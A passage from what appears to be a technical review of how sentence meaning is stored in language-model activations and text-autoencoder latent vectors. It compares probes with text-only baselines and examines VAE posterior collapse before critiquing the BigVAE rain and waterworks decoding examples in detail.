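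Similarity uses the whole vector, so Denning and colleagues also tested whether any part of it encoded the agent. They trained linear classifiers to tell whether two sentences had the same agent and recipient. With only active and passive sentences, a classifier could have succeeded by using the order of the nouns and the presence of "by", so they used twelve constructions, such as "it was the milk that the man gave the woman", and tested on two that were left out of training. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, with 50% expected by chance. One of BERT's attention heads, the components that control how much each word's vector draws on the others, reached 79%. BERT had therefore encoded who did what, but a linear classifier could barely recover it from the sentence vector. The information may still be in the vector in a form that a more flexible classifier might be able to use.

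### How much the text alone predicts

Many influential probing results were published without a strong text baseline. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) revisited four of them and trained simple classifiers on the text given to the model, mostly using counts of short sequences of letters or words. The table shows some of the results alongside the published probe scores for the largest model tested. R² is the share of the variation that a predictor explains.

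| What the probe predicts | Text alone | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide (R²) | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Location of places in New York City (R²) | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Age group of a chatbot's user (accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Truth of a statement, after training on a different kind of statement (accuracy) | 0.49 | 0.97 |

Garg calculates how much of the gap between the text baseline and a perfect score a probe closes. For places worldwide, the probe scores 0.91 and the baseline 0.61, so the probe closes (0.91 − 0.61) ÷ (1 − 0.61), or 77%, of the gap. For New York it closes only 4%, and street and borough names could explain nearly the whole score. The users' ages came from role-played conversations written to reveal them, so the age comparison can't show whether the model also represents age in some other way.

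The truth result is the most relevant to abstract meaning. Garg's text classifier, using wording alone, reached 99% accuracy within a set of statements about which of two numbers is larger. When it was trained on those statements and tested on Spanish–English translations, it fell to chance, while the published probes reached 97%. The probes had therefore picked up something that was not tied to the wording of the training statements, but it did not transfer reliably to negated statements. Probes trained only on statements about cities scored 75% on one model and 37% on another when "not" was inserted into the same statements.

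Text baselines have become common. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the best text baseline. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tests whether activations reveal a text's authorship, uses four baselines, including the average of the token vectors before any processing.

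How much the activations add varies a great deal. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a classifier given only the words of a response detected sycophancy almost as well as the activation probes, trailing them by 0.01 to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the same scale, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports 0.83 from words and 0.97 from activations for sentiment, where phrases such as "not bad" cause errors in a classifier that counts words. For toxic language, words alone already gave 0.90.

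### A probe that lost to seven text features

A text baseline can also beat the probe, as it did in *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026). Each prompt describes a small maze of states with arbitrary labels. The first move is A or B, and each leads down its own branch towards a reward. The language model Gemma-4-31B-it has to answer with the letter of the better branch. Sion tested whether the activation just before the answer reveals the branch that the model is about to reject. The probe had to pick the second state on that branch from six candidates.

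The mazes came in pairs that had the same best move but differed in the rejected branch, and a pair counted as correct only if the probe was right about both mazes. Guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 36, or 0.028. Sion fixed the probe and the criteria beforehand and ran the final test once, on 293 pairs. The probe scored 0.020. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's answer, without activations or path tracing, scored 0.195.

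The baseline's score shows that the target leaked into the text, even though Sion had already replaced an earlier target because that one always had the smallest reward in the prompt. A probe that scored 0.15 would have looked impressive compared with chance but still been worse than the text features.

The probe's failure is much weaker evidence about Gemma. In later checks, the same probe could not reliably identify labels printed in the prompt, even on the chosen branch. It compared the activation with a fixed vector for each label, and these vectors turned out to be unsuitable. Sion replaced them with activations from the positions where the model processes each label, and the score on development data rose to 0.69. But only two states were at the second step, one on each branch, so a probe that recognised the chosen state could identify the other by elimination. A control that did this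 scored 0.82.

Sion then built new pairs that ruled out elimination. Both mazes in a pair had the same chosen move and the same vectors for the candidate labels, but different correct answers, so a probe using only the move and those vectors would be right half the time. The probe was right 52.1% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The same method could identify states on the chosen branch, picking the first one from twelve candidates 88.6% of the time. When the changed rules came before the labels in the prompt, so that the label vectors could differ too, accuracy on the rejected branch rose to 70.3%. Sion treats these later results as exploratory and does not conclude that the rejected branch is absent from the model. Elimination could also mislead tests that use generated text, since a decoder could correctly describe a rejected option from a vector that holds only the chosen one.

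### Content that no probe was built to find

All these methods give a score that readers can compare with the score from the words alone. A fluent restatement doesn't allow this comparison unless the experimenter also scores it with a mismatched vector.

The drawback, as with any probe, is that someone has to choose the question. Ettinger and colleagues could balance their sentences because they had decided to test agents and negation, and their probes used only 14 nouns and verbs. The probes did not detect other content in the vectors.

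Reconstruction probing needs no list of properties, but it scores only the exact words of the source. If the source contains "chased", an activation gets no credit for making "pursued" more likely. To give credit for a restatement, the experimenter has to let a decoder generate text freely.

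## What the latent vector of a text autoencoder stores

In a text autoencoder, the encoder and decoder learn together, so training determines what the encoder stores in the latent vector, or *z*. If the vector can hold a whole sentence, the encoder can store the exact wording. A variational autoencoder (VAE) limits how much the vector can hold, and its first users hoped that the encoder would then keep a sentence's general features and drop its exact words.

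### The variational autoencoder

A plain autoencoder is not trained to arrange its vectors in any sensible order. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, decoded points on the line between the vectors for "i went to the store to buy some groceries" and "horses are my favorite animal". One point produced "horses are to buy any groceries". *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) describes the same weakness in a newer system, where a slight change to the vector could make the decoder produce completely unrelated text.

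A VAE replaces the single point with a region. For a text *x*, training works as follows:

1. The encoder computes a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the vector. Together these define a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, q(*z* | *x*).
2. The system draws *z* at random from that distribution.
3. The decoder predicts each word of *x* from *z* and the correct preceding words.
4. Training adjusts both networks to increase the following quantity:

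E[log p(*x* | *z*)] − β × KL(q(*z* | *x*) ‖ p(*z*))

The first term is the reconstruction term, the average log probability that the decoder gives to the source text. The second is a penalty with weight β. It uses a fixed distribution p(*z*), the prior, which is the same for every text and normally has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each number. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution for *x* departs from the prior. For one number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

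(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) / 2

The KL is 0 for a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which give no information about the text. It is 2.32 nats for a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.) The average KL over all texts is an upper limit on the information that *z* carries about *x*.

With β near zero, the encoder can make its distributions extremely narrow, and the model becomes a plain autoencoder, as *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* (2018) points out. Raising β makes information more expensive, so the encoder keeps only what improves the reconstruction enough to pay for itself. If β is high enough, the distributions for all texts merge into the prior and *z* tells the decoder nothing. (Natural language autoencoders have a written description as their bottleneck instead of a vector.)

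Bowman and colleagues hoped that *z* would carry style, topic and high-level syntax while the decoder handled local word choice. Their examples gave mixed support. From the mean vector for "we looked out at the setting sun", the decoder wrote "they were laughing at the same time", which has the same number of words and "at the" in the same place but describes something unrelated. Another vector sampled for the same sentence gave "i looked up at the blue sky", which is much closer in meaning. They noted that the vectors seemed to hold the number of words and their parts of speech, as well as some topic information.

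### Posterior collapse

In most of Bowman and colleagues' early training runs, the KL divergence fell to zero and the decoder ignored *z*, a failure called posterior collapse. A recurrent decoder can predict most words fairly well from the words before them. Early in training, *z* is noisy and of little help, so the decoder learns to ignore it. The encoder then gets almost no signal about what would be useful to store, and the easiest way for it to reduce the loss is to match the prior.

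The collapsed model still writes good English, so ordinary samples don't reveal the problem. In *Effective Estimation of Deep Generative Language Models*, Pelsmaeker and Aziz (2019) drew different vectors from the prior and used greedy decoding, in which the decoder always chooses the most likely next word. Any difference between outputs must then come from *z*. Every vector gave the same sentence, a company's forecast of its net income. When the decoder sampled words at random instead, the sentences varied, but only because of the sampling.

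Pelsmaeker and Aziz also measured how often the decoder predicted the next word correctly, given the true preceding words. In the collapsed model, a vector encoded from the sentence itself gave no better accuracy than one drawn from the prior. In models that avoided collapse, the sentence's own vector raised accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points.

Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, ran what amounts to a mismatched-vector control. They kept the preceding words fixed, gave the decoder a vector from another sentence, and measured how much its word probabilities changed. One of their settings used free bits, which applies no penalty until the KL divergence exceeds a set allowance.

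| Training condition | Information in *z* about the sentence (nats) | Effect of swapping the vector (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak penalty | 5.545 | 2.087 |
| Strong penalty | 0.327 | 0.021 |
| Strong penalty, plus free bits | 3.934 | 0.599 |

The first information figure is enough to identify one sentence among 256, while the second is less than the information in one yes-or-no answer. The reconstruction loss, which is the negative of the reconstruction term, fell during training in all three conditions, so a falling loss is not evidence that the decoder uses the vector.

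Probes can be misleading here too. Bosc and Vincent (2020), in *Do sequence-to-sequence VAEs learn global features of sentences?*, trained classifiers to tell favourable from unfavourable Yelp reviews using a collapsed VAE. The classifier scored 81.5 out of 100 when given the encoder's means, but only 49.6, which is chance, when given the sampled vectors that the decoder receives. The means differed slightly between reviews, but the much larger random noise hid those differences. Bosc and Vincent point out that many papers evaluate the means without saying so, and may therefore report information that never reaches the decoder.

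### Word dropout and its cost

Bowman and colleagues used two remedies. They started training with a KL weight of zero and raised it gradually, so that the encoder could learn to store information in *z* before the KL term penalized it for doing so. They also used word dropout, which replaces some of the preceding words in the decoder's input with an unknown-word marker during training. This makes *z* more useful for predicting the next word.

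Hiding words from the decoder also makes its English worse. With no words hidden, greedy decoding from a random vector gave a stock line of dialogue ("no," he said). With a quarter hidden, one output was "she put her hand on his shoulder and followed him to the door". With half hidden, the output began to repeat itself ("once again, once again"), and with all of them hidden the decoder produced "i i hear some of of of". The grammar breaks down in the last case because the decoder has no access to its own previous words, so the errors aren't evidence that the vector holds copied wording.

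On a standard collection of newspaper text, the KL was 2 nats with an ordinary decoder and 15 with one that saw no preceding words. But the total loss per test sentence, including the KL, rose from 101 to 125 nats. A language model that also saw no preceding words had a loss of 135 nats, so *z* helped the VAE predict the text, but much less than seeing the preceding words would have.

Word dropout doesn't reliably prevent collapse either. In Pelsmaeker and Aziz's comparison, models trained with it alone still ended with a KL near zero. Methods that set a minimum KL worked better, and they do so without weakening the decoder. However, a minimum KL only guarantees that the encoder's distributions differ from the prior, and doesn't determine what the encoder stores.

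### Which words benefit from the vector

Bosc and Vincent asked where in a text the vector improves the decoder's predictions. They trained VAEs with recurrent encoders and decoders on four datasets, each with 100,000 to 110,000 training texts:

- AGNews, news items in 4 topics
- Amazon, product reviews with 5 levels of sentiment
- Yahoo, questions in 10 topics
- Yelp, reviews labelled favourable or unfavourable

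To prevent collapse, they used free bits, replacing the KL term in the objective with max(KL, λ) so that any KL up to λ doesn't increase the loss. They set λ to 2 or 8 nats. Eight nats can distinguish about 3,000 equally likely possibilities, whereas the topic of a Yahoo question takes at most 2.3 nats. The vector therefore had ample room for the topic or sentiment but far too little for a whole text, since encoding an average Yahoo text with a plain language model took 82 nats.

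The reconstruction loss is a sum over words, so Bosc and Vincent could split it by position. They compared each position with a language model of the same size that had no vector:

relative improvement at position *i* = (loss without *z* − loss with *z*) / loss without *z*

They counted negative values as zero. If the loss on a word falls from 4 nats to 2, for example, the improvement is 50%.

*z* improved prediction mainly for the first few words and near the end of the text. With λ = 8, the loss there was around 50% lower than without the vector. The pattern held on all four datasets. On Yelp with λ = 2, the middle words were slightly harder to predict with *z* than without it. If *z* held mainly topic or style, we would expect the improvement to be spread over the text.

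Bosc and Vincent attribute most of the gain at each position to information about the word there, because information about other words usually helps less. The decoder sees the true preceding words when the loss is measured, so storing the first word can't help it predict the second. Storing the second word can help it predict the first, but usually less than it helps with the second word itself. The gain near the end reflects length. In Yelp reviews, for example, the last punctuation mark always comes just before the end marker, so its position gives the length.

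They then checked whether this showed up in generated text. The VAE in the table was first trained as a plain autoencoder, then training restarted with a new decoder and the KL term. The table compares it with a hypothetical VAE that perfectly stores only the topic or sentiment label. That VAE's best guess is the most common first word, or the most common length, for the label. The figures are percentages of texts.

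| Dataset | Same first word, VAE | Same first word, label only | Same length, VAE | Same length, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 29.6 | 12.9 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Amazon | 42.4 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Yahoo | 56.6 | 11.3 | 17.1 | 4.9 |
| Yelp | 53.0 | 14.1 | 33.7 | 9.7 |

The VAE recovered the first word two to five times as often as would be possible from the label alone. The evidence that it stores length is weaker. The effect is clear for the short Yelp reviews but absent for the longer news items, where the VAE did slightly worse than the label alone.

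Bosc and Vincent suggest that this may happen because the loss early in training is highest on the first words, where the decoder has few or no earlier words to predict from, so training pushes the encoder most strongly to store those words. A larger KL allowance would let the vector cover the middle of the text as well, but they cite earlier work in which higher KL values led to a worse fit and less coherent samples.

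### Why a copied opening looks like control over topic

One AGNews item reads, "Michael Owen heads England's winner in the World Cup qualifier against Azerbaijan." From its vector, the VAE wrote that "Michael Owen will be sidelined for the rest of the season". Both sentences are about football, but the vector may hold little more than the name. Once the decoder has written "Michael Owen", its language prior makes football the likely subject of the rest, even if the vector doesn't store the topic. An ordinary language model prompted with only the name could produce the same result.

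A mismatched-vector control would not detect this, because a vector from another text has a different opening and would also change the topic. What helps is to measure how much the opening reveals by itself. Bosc and Vincent trained simple classifiers on either the first three words or the whole text (scores out of 100):

| Dataset | First three words | All words |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 71.9 | 89.0 |
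| Amazon | 29.7 | 48.9 |
| Yahoo | 19.1 | 63.0 |
| Yelp | 82.4 | 96.5 |

On AGNews and Yelp, a vector that stored only the opening would seem to control topic or sentiment quite well. On Yahoo it would mostly fail, since many questions begin with something like "what is the difference between". The generated texts fit this account. A classifier trained on the original labels gave the VAE's reconstructions an agreement score of about 80 on AGNews and Yelp, but only about 24 on Amazon and Yahoo. (The last two also have more classes, so their scores would be lower anyway.)

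In an Amazon example, the VAE's output opens like the source but gives the opposite opinion. The source is "This movie is horrible. The story, the acting, the directing. Just horrible." The output was "This is a great movie. I love it." Bosc and Vincent picked their examples by hand, so the examples illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it is.

Another way to remove the advantage of a copied opening is to make the decoder continue an existing text, as the BigVAE experiment does.

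### Variants that store less of the opening

Bosc and Vincent tried three changes. The first removed word order from the encoder's input. The second used a pretrained language model with frozen weights as the encoder. The third replaced the decoder during the first stage of training with a unigram decoder, which predicts a single set of word probabilities for the whole text and so gains nothing from knowing which word comes first. To generate text, they then froze the encoder and trained an ordinary recurrent decoder on its vectors.

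The table compares the VAE from the previous experiments with a version that uses a unigram decoder and a recurrent encoder. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Label agreement, original → variant | Same first word (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 80.2 → 82.0 | 29.6 → 13.9 | 34.8 → 36.0 |
| Amazon | 24.5 → 34.1 | 42.4 → 22.1 | 44.5 → 45.4 |
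| Yahoo | 23.8 → 27.1 | 56.6 → 37.7 | 48.8 → 50.0 |
| Yelp | 81.7 → 80.9 | 53.0 → 32.0 | 31.7 → 33.1 |

The variant copied the first word much less often, though its perplexity was slightly higher. Its label agreement rose most on Amazon, where the opening is a poor predictor of the label. Agreement barely changed on AGNews and Yelp, but the variant's openings there were more varied. For the Michael Owen item, it generated text about England's coach and a World Cup qualifier against Wales, without mentioning Owen.

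The decoder used in training affected what the vector stored more than the encoder did. With a unigram decoder, encoders with and without word order gave nearly the same results. With a recurrent decoder, recurrent encoders learned to store the start of the text. One such encoder kept the highest value that each of 512 numbers reached anywhere in the text. On Yelp, 68 of those numbers nearly always took their value from the first word, so they effectively stored that word, even though keeping the highest values should favour general features.

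These variants store more global information, but not necessarily the idea. A unigram decoder gives "The storm delayed the train, not the bus" and "The storm delayed the bus, not the train" the same score from any vector, so training doesn't push the encoder to distinguish them. It encourages the encoder to store which words are likely to occur, which is close to topic. Schumann (2018), in *Unsupervised Abstractive Sentence Summarization using Length Controlled Variational Autoencoder*, had already used a similar word-prediction loss to keep *z* from storing the start of the sentence, and that loss has the same limitation.

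### Pretrained language models as encoder and decoder

Bosc and Vincent's networks were small and learned only from the four datasets. Newer autoencoders start from pretrained language models. *LangVAE and LangSpace* (Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents LangVAE, which freezes both the encoder and the decoder and trains only the layers between them. These layers compress the encoder's output into a vector of 128 numbers, then convert the vector into extra entries in the decoder's cache. Because the cache normally holds what the decoder has computed for earlier tokens, the vector works like additional context.

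Carvalho and colleagues trained LangVAE on about 12,400 short explanations, such as "animals require food to survive". They measured reconstruction with BLEU, which compares short word sequences in the output with those in the source (1 is a perfect match). In some runs, the encoder also received labels for each word's semantic role, such as the performer of an action.

| Encoder | GPT-2 decoder | GPT-2, with role labels | Mistral 7B decoder | Mistral 7B, with role labels |
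|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Stella | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

With Flan-T5 as the encoder, the score depends almost entirely on the decoder and the labels, so a low score is weak evidence about what the encoder's activations contain. High scores should also be treated with caution because some of the 200 test sentences came from the training data. Reconstruction quality also did not predict how well the vector separated different semantic features. The pair with the best BLEU score, BERT and GPT-2 with role labels, scored lowest on one of the three measures of separation.

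The space between vectors is far smoother in LangVAE than in the plain autoencoder of 2015. LangVAE produced "nonhumans require water for survival" and "animals require water to live" on the way from "humans require freshwater for survival" to "animals require food to survive". But the two endpoints share a sentence pattern, and replacing a word or two at a time would give much the same series. A larger version trained on dictionary text went from "a primary schooler" to "a college student" through "a junior school", "a high school" and "a high student". Carvalho and colleagues see this as a semantic progression, which is reasonable, but "a high student" looks like a mix of the phrases before and after it.

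They do not report the loss by position or how often the decoder reproduces the first word. Both would be worth measuring, because a pretrained decoder has a much stronger language prior than Bosc and Vincent's decoder and can build a sensible sentence from even less information. Given only "animals require", it could easily supply "food to survive".

Other recent systems give the encoder more room. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (Pathak, Jain and Berg, 2026) splits one pretrained language model into an encoder and a decoder and passes 256 vectors between them. The best version reproduced 97.4% of news texts of up to 1,024 tokens word for word. Its 256 vectors contain about 229,000 numbers, enough to store both wording and meaning with little trade-off, so the result doesn't show which the encoder would keep if it had less room.

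The older problems persist despite pretraining and extra latent capacity. In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, which packs four tokens into each vector, some of the vector's dimensions still collapsed to the prior. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) adds a third term to the VAE objective, a loss for predicting masked words, to stop the decoder from merely memorising surface text. Bosc and Vincent had suggested combining VAEs with this kind of training, since a model can't fill in missing words just by copying its input.

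## Decoding one sentence vector in different contexts: the BigVAE experiment

When a decoder has to continue an existing passage, copying the source's opening words usually fits badly, so the output shows what else the decoder can do with the vector. On 20 October 2023, a developer writing as "jdp" published a test of this kind, *Revealing Intentionality In Language Models Through AdaVAE Guided Sampling*, on the discussion forum LessWrong. The developer is evidently John David Pressman, who released the model's files, *BigVAE-Mistral-7B-v0.2*, from the account jdpressman.

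Pressman wanted to find out whether a language model's text is about anything, or only imitates text that is. Pressman argues that placing related words close together is not enough for meaning, because a representation must also be applicable in many contexts. In practice, this means a sentence vector holds something more abstract than the sentence's wording if a decoder can "decode it to a fitting interpretation in different contexts".

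### How BigVAE works

BigVAE is a variational autoencoder built from Mistral 7B. Its encoder and decoder are both Mistral with a LoRA, a small set of added weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. The encoder reads a span of 64 tokens and compresses it into one vector of 768 numbers. Training has two phases:

1. The decoder learns to reproduce the 64 tokens from the vector. Pressman reports that an added attention mechanism mostly or completely prevented posterior collapse, in which the decoder ignores the vector.
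2. Pressman freezes the encoder, resets the decoder's LoRA and gives the decoder the preceding text as well. The decoder learns to write the encoded span and then the 64 tokens after it.

The whole process took only 1 billion tokens of text and about 24 hours on eight H100 processors, according to *BigVAE Mistral 7B v0.2*, the page that documents the model.

Call the preceding text *c*, the encoded span *x*₁ and the next span *x*₂. The second phase increases

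log p(*x*₁, *x*₂ | *z*, *c*), where *z* is the vector of *x*₁.

During training, the vector always comes from the passage that follows the context, and the correct output always begins with an exact copy of that passage. Pressman's test instead combines a context with the vector of an unrelated text. Training includes no such pairs, so how the decoder handles them is an open question.

One commenter on the post hoped that a decoder that has learned to use the vector as evidence about the coming text might also handle other kinds of evidence, such as a summary or an outline. But the decoder could instead be treating the vector as a damaged copy of the original wording. The vector is noisy, so even in training the decoder has to use the context to settle details that the vector leaves unclear, such as names and pronouns. This would produce text that fits the context even if the vector held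 no abstract idea.

### The waterworks in a story and in a dialogue

Pressman's first source text describes "the waterworks", a strange water park in an imaginary world. Its oozing green water is soothing, and people go there to relax. Monsters are rumoured to roam there, though "you" have never seen them.

One context is a second-person story about a dreamer who has just left a childhood dollar store and is walking through a mall. The other is a dialogue in which characters such as Claude Shannon and Andrey Kolmogorov discuss whether enough knowledge would let someone predict the future. Pressman posted one output for each context.

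In the story, the dreamer arrives at "Weird Phenomenaburgh", an ominous place with green, oozing water and a strange reputation. In the dialogue, a new speaker asks "What is this ooze that you're talking about?" and then discusses people who leak information under stress and the power of rumours. Pressman judged these to be reasonable applications of the same idea to two very different contexts.

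That is partly right for the story. The output is about a strange, watery place that the dreamer knows by rumour, although it has lost the monsters and turned soothing into ominous. The dialogue keeps much less. It has no park, nothing soothing and no monsters, and what remains is mostly wording. The post doesn't line up the phrases, but they correspond closely:

| Source | Story | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
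| "green oozing water" | "green and oozing water" | "this ooze" |
| "strangely soothing" | "strangely ominous" | – |
| "People frequently return" | "People occasionally roam" | "People frequently ooze" |
| "Some rumors hold that" | "you hold on to the rumor" | "So-called rumors hold" |
| "but you've never seen them" | "but you don't really feel it" | – |

The phrases come in the same order in all three texts. "Hold" also appears next to "rumor" in each, though its meaning changes. In the source, rumours hold that something is true, in the story the dreamer holds on to one, and in the dialogue they hold power over people. A vector that contained only the idea of a strange but relaxing place would not explain why the decoder wrote "People frequently" in a debate about prediction. Pressman did not run an unrelated vector for comparison, but this much agreement in two contexts is hard to attribute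 to chance.

Fit with the context is weak evidence that the vector holds meaning, because a language model tends to continue in the style of the text it is given. The model could produce the speaker labels in the dialogue and the "you" in the story without the vector. The story's context also leads naturally to strange places, since it describes an explorer of dreams on the way to a memory. Pressman's criterion should therefore also require that the output change in the right way when the source changes.

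### Four attempts at a rainy walk

When a reader commented that such abstract examples were hard to evaluate, Pressman replied with a plainer one. In the context, a little girl walks her dog on a clear day, everything is "bright and happy", and they stop at a field of flowers. In the source, a first-person narrator describes a sudden spring downpour that drenched "every part of my clothes" and left the streets running with water. The narrator was happy because they liked rain.

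Pressman posted four outputs for this one pair of texts. The tally below is a hand count, not Pressman's analysis. It covers 15 content words that occur in the source but not in the context: warning, begin, rain, see, torrential, downpour, part, clothes, soak, street, fill, water, spring, like and enjoy. Inflected forms of these words count as matches, and the tally leaves out "have", "get" and "make".

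| Sample | What happens | After "every part of" | Source words in the output | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The girl enjoys the flowers, and the dog walks off | "the turf" | see, part, like | 3/15 |
| 2 | The girl finds a spring and likes getting wet | "her walks" | like, part, see, spring, water, begin | 6/15 |
| 3 | Heavy rain wets the streets and soaks the dog | "the ground" | torrential, part, rain, street, soak | 5/15 |
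| 4 | The girl walks in blinding sun and goes home | "her parts" | part, like, street, see | 4/15 |

"Every part of" appears in all four samples, but rain falls in only one. The phrase has no special connection with rain or with walking a dog, so its repetition looks like copied wording. It also garbles the fourth sample, where the sun is "tormenting every part of her parts".

That sample also keeps the order of the source, which has "torrential", then "every part of", then the streets, then happiness. It repeats "every part of", the streets and happiness, but has "tormenting" instead of "torrential" and hot sun instead of rain. If Mistral splits "torrential" into several tokens, a decoder that recovered only the first could have completed it as "tormenting". The odd name "Tori Tori" in the second sample may have the same origin, in which case only part of the word leaked.

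"Spring" means the season in the source text but water coming out of the ground in the second sample, which suggests that the sample kept the word without its meaning. However, the girl goes to the spring partly because she likes getting wet, much as the narrator enjoys being soaked. A spring is also a sensible way to get someone wet in a dry field. The sample may therefore have kept both the word and part of the idea.

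The first sample has nothing to do with rain, but it keeps the source's pattern of explaining happiness with two clauses joined by a comma. The source's narrator is happy "because I like the rain, I enjoyed getting soaked", and the girl in the sample is happy because "she liked the colors, she liked the way" the flowers made her feel.

The third sample is the best evidence that the vector holds an abstract idea. "Without warning it began to rain" becomes a peace "disturbed by a torrential part of rain", which restates the sudden interruption in mostly different words. The narrator's pleasure becomes the girl's in "It made the girl so happy because she loved the rain." Pressman cites this move from first to third person as an example of applying an experience from one context in another. The description fits, because the girl takes the narrator's role and is happy for the same reason. But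 the context is already a third-person story about a girl, so the decoder could have changed "me" to "the girl" while repairing a copied sentence. The output also contains "every part of", "torrential" and "streets", so it doesn't rule out copying.

### A simple leakage rate

The tally excludes "happy" because the context already contains it. The word occurs in three of the four outputs, but the decoder might well have written it with no vector at all, or with an unrelated one. Counting it would treat the context's influence as evidence about the vector. The construction "made her happy because" is more informative, since the context contains the word "happy" but not the construction.

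Common words cause a similar problem. Children's stories are full of characters who see and like things, so some overlap will occur with any source. A mismatched vector gives an estimate of it. Let *W* be the set of source content words that are absent from the context, and let Y(*z*) be the set of words in the output for vector *z*. Then

leakage rate = |*W* ∩ Y(*z*)| / |*W*| − |*W* ∩ Y(*z*′)| / |*W*|,

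where *z*′ comes from an unrelated text. Each term is the share of the words in *W* that turn up in the output, and both should be averages over many samples.

For the rain outputs, the first term is (3 + 6 + 5 + 4) ÷ 60, or 0.30. The second term is unknown because the post contains no mismatched-vector control. Suppose outputs from unrelated vectors all contained "see" and "like" but none of the other 13 words. The second term would be 2 ÷ 15, or 0.13, and the leakage rate would be 0.17. If they all also contained "part" and "begin", the leakage rate would fall to 0.03. Four samples from one pair of texts are far too few to choose between such values.

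The rate measures how much wording carries over, which is not quite the same as word leakage. The third sample has the second-highest share because it is about rain and uses the word "rain", as almost any good restatement would. To measure leakage, a judge would have to mark which words the idea requires. The count also includes "spring" even though its sense has changed, leaves out "tormenting", and gives "torrential" no more weight than "see". It does make the comparison with an unrelated vector explicit.

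A low leakage rate would not show abstraction either, because a decoder that did not use the vector would generate the same kind of text with *z* and *z*′, and its rate would be about zero.

### Cherry-picking and weak steering

The reader who had asked for plainer examples thought the third rain sample was good, the second okay and the other two not very good. That agrees with the tally, at least for the rain itself. The reader also wanted to see a concrete text decoded in two different contexts. The rain example is easier to judge than the waterworks example, but it uses only one context, so it doesn't meet that criterion by itself.

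Another commenter, who had tried the model for a separate project, wrote that the results seemed cherry-picked, unless they were using the code incorrectly. In their tests, the vectors did not steer the output or reconstruct their source texts very well. Pressman posted two poor rain samples beside the better ones, which counts somewhat against cherry-picking, but four samples are too few to show how often the model succeeds.

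The complaint about reconstruction affects the interpretation more. If BigVAE can't reproduce a text in the setting it was trained for, changed words in a new context may be ordinary copying errors. For example, a change from rain to sun looks more like an error than an adaptation to a clear day. One check is to give the decoder a context and the vector of the passage that actually follows it, then measure how much of that passage the decoder recovers. Only changes beyond the error rate found in this check would need context to explain them.

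Pressman replied to the first reader that the technique did not yet give full control, and that the examples were a lower bound on what it could do. Researchers had put little effort into text VAEs compared with ordinary language models, and Pressman had not yet added classifier-free guidance, which had greatly improved image generators. Guidance exaggerates the difference between the output with a guiding signal and the output without it. It might well have brought rain into more of the samples, but it could also have brought in more of "every part of", since it strengthens whatever the vector contributes. The reply is therefore much more relevant to how useful BigVAE could become than to whether its vectors hold ideas or wording.

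Pressman also infers that Mistral must already contain the abstract representation, because so little extra training was needed to reach it. That is plausible, but the training created the 768-number vector and taught the decoder to use it. Success in this test would therefore show what the combined system can do, and provide only indirect evidence of what Mistral's own activations contain.

### Other causes of broken grammar

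The phrase "Every part of her parts" looks like the result of a conflict between the vector and the context, but several features of the system could have produced it.

The training rewards copying, so the decoder may reproduce source words even if the vector also holds the idea. Of the 18 matches in the rain tally, 16 first occur in the first half of their output, roughly where the decoder learned to reproduce the encoded span before generating the next one.

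In a longer experiment in the post, copying increases with the influence of the vector. Pressman had BigVAE continue the Shannon dialogue for ten spans while mixing in the vector of a chosen ending, raising its weight from 15% on the first span to just over 100% on the last. The ending calls "you" "the most powerful word in the English language", and the output eventually calls "yes" "the most powerful word in a theorem's vocabulary". The output also repeats the phrase "a mind capable of comprehending". The sentence keeps nearly the same frame, but it is now about a word the dialogue had been discussing. Pressman expected something like this because the encoder was frozen before the decoder received any context, so the encoder's vectors still represent particular texts.

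The length of the vector may matter too. Before decoding, Pressman's code stretches every vector to a length of 25. If each of the 768 numbers had a standard deviation of 1, as in a VAE's usual prior, a typical vector would have a length of √768, or about 27.7, so 25 is a reasonable value. But Pressman describes the step as amplifying the vector, which implies that it was shorter before. A decoder given a stretched vector could follow the source too closely and neglect the context. Averaging, by contrast, shortens vectors. The average of two unrelated vectors of length 27.7 is about 19.6 long, so the methods in the post that mix vectors rescale the result. Repeating the rain test at several lengths would show whether the grammar depends on the vector's length.

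In the first version, Pressman set the weight of the KL penalty to 0.01, and averages of vectors and points between them did not decode properly. Bowman and colleagues had found the same weakness in plain autoencoders. Raising the weight to 0.1 solved the problem, but a higher weight makes the vector a less precise record of its source. The decoder then has to fill in more, which can also lead to bad sentences.

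Sampling also adds errors. The published code chooses words partly at random and draws the vector at random around the encoder's mean, so the four rain outputs may not come from exactly the same vector. After "every part of her", the sentence needed a noun, and one unlucky choice was enough to spoil it. The third sample repeats a whole sentence about the girl's happiness, which is a common fault in language models and has no clear connection with the source.

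Finally, BigVAE may produce poor English in general. The sample text in *BigVAE Mistral 7B v0.2* contains "the mean and variance of Grade had a difficult time seeing it", and its characters' names keep changing. That text was generated by averaging several vectors and joining fixed-length spans, so some of the errors may come from the joins. Pressman also trained the model with Mistral's weights stored at 4-bit precision. Without a sample from ordinary, matched vectors, broken grammar in the rain outputs can't be attributed to copied wording in the vector.

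### Ordinary prompts leak as well

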